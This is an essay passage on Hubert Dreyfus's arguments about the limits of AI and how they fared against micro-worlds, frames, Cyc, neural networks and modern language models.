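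Dreyfus conceded that people might someday build an artificial organism from components sufficiently like those of a human being, as long as it was not a digital computer. Williams also replied to this point, arguing that if people could build such an organism, they would understand how its structure produced its behaviour, and he did not see why a digital computer could not then model it.

Two letter writers found gaps in this reply. The philosopher John Haugeland, writing in The New York Review of Books in June 1974, suggested that the brain may not divide into parts with separate functions, so making a brain might not bring that kind of understanding. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks (1973) pointed out that there might be physical systems that no digital computer can simulate. He wrote that it was still an open question whether a digital computer could even approximate the motion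 of three bodies under their mutual gravity. These are only possibilities, and Wilks found it hard to see how anyone could use such a physical system to simulate human behaviour.

### Impossible, or only difficult?

Dreyfus was inconsistent about how much he had shown. In one place he says that the human form of life "cannot be programmed", and in another that it is unprogrammable "using presently conceivable techniques". Williams took him to be attempting a proof of impossibility. In a reply printed in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus said he had explicitly denied this. He wrote that he had found a pattern in which programs succeeded when only a few clearly specifiable facts were relevant, like the colour and position of the pieces in checkers, and failed when almost any fact might be. Williams apologised for overlooking the denial, but he still found it unclear what Dreyfus was trying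 to show, and thought that many of the philosophical arguments could not show anything relevant.

The regress argument is not a proof. It depends on the premise that no fact has the same significance in every situation, which Dreyfus supported mainly by pointing out that nobody had found such a fact. Dreyfus also assumed that a program must identify the context before it can interpret anything, but a program could guess the context from a few clues, try an interpretation, and revise the guess if the result made no sense.

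Dreyfus argued that a machine betting on horses would have to ignore some factors that might be relevant, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's quarrel with the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any human gambler has the same weakness. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", which is holding machines to a standard that people do not meet.

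Williams raised a different objection. Dreyfus, following Wittgenstein, held that the regress stops for people at certain basic facts about human life and practice. Williams agreed that there are such facts but saw no reason why they could not be explained. If they can be explained, it is unclear why nobody could build some adequate version of them into a machine.

So the regress shows a serious difficulty. A program that guesses still needs a good way to guess which of many facts are relevant, and neither critic described one. Papert accepted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. Williams granted that machines might need "systems quite undreamed of in practice" to do many things that people find simple. The difficulty is worst when programmers have to write down in advance what might be relevant, as they did for the programs in Minsky's anthology.

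### What Dreyfus predicted

Dreyfus concluded that further significant progress in AI was "extremely unlikely". To explain where programs had succeeded and where they would fail, he divided intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Learning by rote; translating word by word from a dictionary | Decision trees, list searches and templates |
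| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; proofs that follow a mechanical procedure | Algorithms |
| Complex formal | Chess and go; proofs with no mechanical procedure | Heuristics that cut down the search |
| Nonformal | Riddles; translating natural language in context; recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus expected computers to do well in the first two areas and to have partial success with complex formal problems. He thought it was a mistake to treat the nonformal area as just the next level of complexity, because success at logic or checkers would then look like progress toward understanding English. For the short run, he recommended that people and computers work together. For example, a chess player could pick a promising part of the board and have the machine count out the moves, and a translator could use a mechanical dictionary that ranked the possible meanings of a word.

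In 1965 Dreyfus had said that computers could handle only two of the four areas, and he had put checkers inside that boundary and chess outside it. He also wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable, and if it was not, the boundary must lie beyond the ability of most human players.

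Papert also attacked Dreyfus's reasons for separating chess from checkers. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Even with only five possible moves per turn, that would be 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, roughly three times the number of microseconds in a year. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus classed chess as partly programmable and cited a checkers program to show what heuristics could do in the same area. He had moved the boundary in seven years, but he had not softened his view of the nonformal area.

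Dreyfus was more cautious in judging machines that learn. His objection was to programming adult intelligence directly, which he compared to Athena springing fully grown from the head of Zeus. A machine might instead start with a few fixed responses, like a baby's response to a smile, and learn from there. He doubted that this would avoid the problem, because nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to flexible ones, and because the psychologist Jean Piaget's work suggested that learning requires the same abilities as mature intelligence. But he left the question open because he thought it was beyond the psychology and computing of the time.

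Dreyfus gave neural networks much less thought. Frank Rosenblatt had built perceptrons, networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. Dreyfus dismissed this research in one sentence, saying that it had produced "no interesting results" and some fantastic promises. His endnote relies on a critical study of perceptrons by his opponents Minsky and Papert. In another endnote he was more careful, warning that even if simple perceptrons could not learn certain things, a sufficiently complex neural network still might.

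## What happened when researchers tried to go further?

When *What Computers Can't Do* came out in January 1972, reviewers who worked in AI objected that the programs it criticised were out of date. Dreyfus wrote a long reply for the 1979 edition, then reprinted it in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) with an account of later developments. By then researchers had tried two ways of improving on the programs of the 1960s. Some still wrote knowledge by hand, but organised it better and wrote much more of it. Others built neural networks that learned from examples.

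### Micro-worlds

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) planned to build a collection of micro-worlds, small artificial domains in which a program can have all the knowledge it needs. They called a micro-world a "fairyland" because nearly every statement about it would be false of the real world. They wanted such models because engineers rely on them. An engineer might assume that a machine's parts are perfectly rigid and frictionless, then calculate that it offers infinite resistance to vibration at some frequency. The result is absurd, but the engineer can infer that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency, add damping to the model and look more closely. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) hoped eventually to learn how to "knit" many micro-worlds together.

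The best-known micro-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis at MIT. It simulated a robot arm that moved toy blocks and pyramids, and it took typed commands and questions in English. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not understand which one. Later, after one of its answers mentioned a single pyramid, it took the same phrase to mean that one. When the user said that he owned the blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid, SHRDLU turned this into two new rules and answered correctly that he did not own the box, which had a pyramid in it.

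Patrick Winston's program learned concepts from labelled examples. In one experiment, it started with a column of three bricks. After being given an untidy stack labelled as not a column, it required the blocks to line up. After a column containing a wedge, it replaced "brick" with "prism". The next example was a column of four blocks. The program's only class containing both three and four was "integer", so it allowed a column to have any number of blocks. According to Minsky and Papert, Winston's program also solved, with little modification, some puzzles of the kind that ANALOGY solved.

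Dreyfus had looked for a successor to ANALOGY and found none. This was one, but it still worked only on simple figures with relations that a programmer had supplied. Dreyfus granted that SHRDLU was more general than STUDENT, because it did not have to turn every text into equations. But Minsky and Papert acknowledged that each of their "toy" programs could do only one kind of thing and usually needed major redesign to do another.

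Eugene Charniak, a graduate student at MIT, took on a harder problem by trying to write a program that could understand children's stories. In one story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. The program has to recognise that she is bargaining. It would misunderstand the story if it took her remark as fact, and recording the remark as her opinion would not be enough. Minsky and Papert listed the knowledge this would require, including knowledge of owning, presents, stealing, pretending, and how children compare the value of food and toys. The list seemed endless at first, they wrote, but "it is only large." They thought the equivalent of less than a million statements could orient a powerful intelligence to the real world, but that it was unreasonable to start collecting them before there were convincing prototypes.

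Dreyfus concluded that the same list had no natural end. In a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called Charniak's project a "striking failure" and contrasted it with SHRDLU, whose facts about blocks could be separated from everything else. He thought giving and wanting were too closely tied to the rest of human life for that.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering, developed this argument in 1988 in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They pointed out that the worlds of business and theatre make sense only to people who already share many ordinary concerns. Each is an elaboration of the everyday world, so researchers cannot build the everyday world by combining them. They called micro-worlds "isolated meaningless domains". Simplified models work in physics because the same laws presumably govern simple and complicated cases, but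 the brothers saw no reason to expect this of bargaining or flattery.

This shifts the burden of proof to Minsky and Papert but does not show their plan was impossible. The stronger evidence is that the plan stalled. Winograd lost faith in extending micro-worlds, and by the 1980s he was teaching Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main philosophical sources, in his computer science course at Stanford.

### The Lighthill report

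The Science Research Council, the British government's main funder of university science, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for a survey. The survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), has July 1972 on its first page, and the Council published it in 1973. Dreyfus's letter gives March 1972, which seems to be a mistake.

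Lighthill found the previous 25 years fairly encouraging for programs that used detailed human knowledge of a specialised field, but "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose programs. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations that Raphael and Quillian had encountered on a small scale.

Dreyfus welcomed the conclusion but thought the explanation was too weak, since someone might soon find heuristics that reduced the search. Lighthill's report is also limited as independent evidence. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited many authors but no specific papers. Like Dreyfus's first argument, the report also predicted future results from past disappointments.

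### Frames

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) wrote that most theories in AI and psychology had been "too minute, local, and unstructured" to account for common sense. He wanted to move away from treating knowledge as "collections of separate, simple fragments", a habit he attributed to behaviourists and logic-minded AI researchers. His own earlier estimate of a hundred thousand facts had encouraged the same view of knowledge.

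He proposed a larger unit, the frame, which describes a typical situation such as a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation. Below them are slots for the details, and most slots already contain a default value, which is what one would normally expect. A program would use a frame roughly like this:

1. It picks a frame on the basis of a few clues.
2. It checks whether the frame fits, and replaces defaults with what it actually finds.
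3. If the frame fits badly, it uses the mismatch to choose another one.

Suppose a program had one frame for a family home and another for a spy film. Given "The box was in the pen," it could take the pen to be a playpen in the home frame and a fountain pen in the spy frame, and switch frames if its initial guess made no sense. This answers part of Dreyfus's regress, because the program can start interpreting before it is certain what the situation is.

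The answer depends on having the right frames and finding them quickly, but Minsky did not explain how to do either. He apologised for often proposing representations "without specifying the processes that will use them", and said he had written as though it were obvious how to attach and link the parts of a frame, when it was not.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that Minsky had unknowingly repeated the work of the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Husserl had also described objects using fixed features plus expectations that experience could revise. He spent 25 years trying to spell these out, found that each description had to include more and more of everyday life, and called the project an "infinite task". The parallel is close, but Husserl had no computer and wanted a complete account, while a programmer might settle for one that was good enough. Even so, by 1988 the brothers could report that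 researchers had tried frames and similar structures without solving the problem of common sense. Minsky himself had told a reporter in 1982 that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

### Cyc

Nobody had yet tested Minsky's numbers, because nobody had written down anything like a million facts. Douglas Lenat set out to do this in 1984 with a project called Cyc.

Lenat had reached the idea through an earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, which he wrote for his doctorate in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristic rules for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped finding much of interest. Adding more heuristics helped only for a while. A successor that could invent its own heuristics had similar trouble. Lenat concluded that the programs stopped because they had too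 little knowledge, and that the solution was to give one program the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. One of his examples was that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

Lenat accepted that Cyc would face the large database problem. He proposed to solve it by adding more knowledge, about which facts to use and when. He would wait until Cyc was finding distant analogies slowly, study what people know that lets them find such analogies faster, and add that knowledge to Cyc.

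Dreyfus considered it hopeless to add rules about which facts to use, since those rules are "just more meaningless facts" and might make matters worse. But adding information can make a search faster, as an index does for a book. His better point was that people seem to find what is relevant more easily the more they know about a subject. He took this as a sign that people do not store their knowledge as a list of facts.

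Dreyfus also doubted that facts could capture social skills. In some societies, a person who receives a gift has to give something back, but returning an identical object at once is an insult. People who grow up there know what to give and when, and occasionally someone invents a new kind of gift that everybody recognises as right. Dreyfus argued that a database of past customs would fail to account for the new gift. Lenat said on television that Cyc had a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus predicted that the whole approach would probably be over by the end of the century.

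It lasted much longer. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, at a cost of around $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That comes to roughly $7 an assertion, or 15,000 assertions for each person-year. Set against Minsky's figures, it looks like this:

| Minsky's estimate | Items | Size of Cyc in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good sense (1968) | 100,000 | 300 times as many |
| Very great intelligence (1968) | 1 million | 30 times as many |
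| The same, with his tenfold allowance for doubters | 10 million | 3 times as many |
| Humanlike reasoning (2005) | "a few dozen millions" | About the same |

The last row comes from *Common Sense*, a draft chapter in which Minsky (2005) credited Cyc as the first large-scale attempt to catalogue such knowledge and raised his own estimate. He reasoned that a person knows thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand other things, which suggested about a million items in each important area of life. It is easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred. Minsky used the same loose method as in 1968. His figures for what we know about other people still multiply to about ten thousand each, so the million comes almost entirely from the words.

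Cyc did produce a working business. Cycorp, the company that ran it, has been funded entirely by commercial work since 2016, which is unusual for a small firm with such an ambitious aim. But Cyc's known applications use methods that were already standard in expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules), data integration and information retrieval. Lenat had hoped for a larger result, that once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened.

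Cyc is strong but not conclusive evidence against the idea that intelligence mainly requires enough hand-written facts. It had the required number of assertions, a determined leader and four decades. But an "assertion" in Cyc may not be the same size as one of Minsky's "elements of knowledge". The project also followed one man's design, published little about how well it worked, and did not compete on public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot easily tell where it failed. Finally, Minsky had always said that the facts must be "properly organized", and a defender could say that Cyc's were not, though that reply could excuse any failure unless someone can say in advance what proper organisation is.

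### Dreyfus on neural networks

In 1972 Dreyfus had relied on Minsky and Papert's critique of perceptrons, but by 1988 he thought it had misled people. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that its mathematical results covered networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, while its conclusion suggested that adding layers would not help. In the 1980s researchers trained networks with several layers and had surprising success.

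The Dreyfus brothers liked the philosophical implications of neural networks. They believed that common sense is a skill, so a child who plays with water for years may learn what to do in a vast number of typical cases without any theory of liquids. A network learns in a similar way. One called NETtalk learned to read English text aloud, and researchers who trained it from different random starting points found no consistent set of features inside it. Dreyfus took this as a sign that a system could have a skill without a theory of it.

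But Dreyfus did not expect networks to succeed. He wrote, both with his brother and in his 1992 introduction, that they might only be getting a "deserved chance to fail". His main worry was generalisation, which he illustrated with an unsourced story about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well until the researchers took new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had all come from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. Sorting pictures by shadow is not logically wrong, but we call it a mistake because we know what the army wanted. Dreyfus thought a network would have to share much of our common sense before it generalised as we do.

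He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. He cited a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He thought that to get further, a program would have to learn which features of a situation matter. But a feature may matter only in combination with others, or only in some situations, so the statistics the program needed would grow exponentially. The brain might manage this with its enormous number of connections, but he thought no foreseeable computer could. He concluded that substantial progress toward this kind of AI was "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

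Dreyfus doubted neural networks because they lacked human bodies and concerns. Minsky was no more optimistic, but his objection was nearly the opposite, that they lacked symbols. In 2005 he wrote that he expected very large neural networks "to never develop much cleverness", because they represent all their knowledge as numbers. He thought a network could not form the concepts it needed to understand those numbers without some higher level that could reflect on them.

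### Language models

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. Anything the model has learned about boxes and pens comes from how people write about them, and nobody enters the fact that toy boxes do not fit inside fountain pens.

Such models do much of what the programs of 1968 were meant to lead to. A user can type in an algebra problem as the textbook prints it, whereas Bobrow had to reword it for STUDENT. The same model can translate a letter or answer questions about a children's story. Lenat once used the sentences "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it" to show how much knowledge a reader needs to tell what "it" means, and models now handle such sentences routinely. Success on well-known examples proves little by itself, since the training text may include both the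 example and its explanation. People's daily use of these models on text that nobody has prepared for them is stronger evidence. The models still make mistakes, including some that a child would not make.

AI has also gone far beyond Dreyfus's expectations in mathematics. He had expected computers to have only partial success with proofs that follow no mechanical procedure. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

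This result refutes his forecast about formal problems, but it bears less on his argument about relevance, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the mathematician's temper or the weather. Translation and ordinary conversation, where almost anything might matter, test that argument better.

A prediction in Dreyfus's later writings can be tested quite directly with language models. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that a network which learned to generalise as people do, without a trainer specifying the answers, would have to share our needs and emotions and have "a humanlike body". In the television debate about Cyc, someone brought up Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, feelings and long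 practice in dealing with people, and that these might explain how she could learn from the books. A language model that learns from text alone has none of them. If it can work out what Janet is up to when she criticises Bill's ball, then at least that much understanding does not require a body.

But Dreyfus had also argued that when a network is trained on examples, the person who chooses them is really "furnishing the intelligence". One could say the same of the millions of people who wrote the text that a language model learns from. They had bodies and needs, and they decided what was worth mentioning. On this view, the model's sense of relevance comes from them, and one would expect it to do worst in situations that people have not written about. But children also learn much of what matters from other people, so learning it from others does not by itself show that a model lacks understanding.
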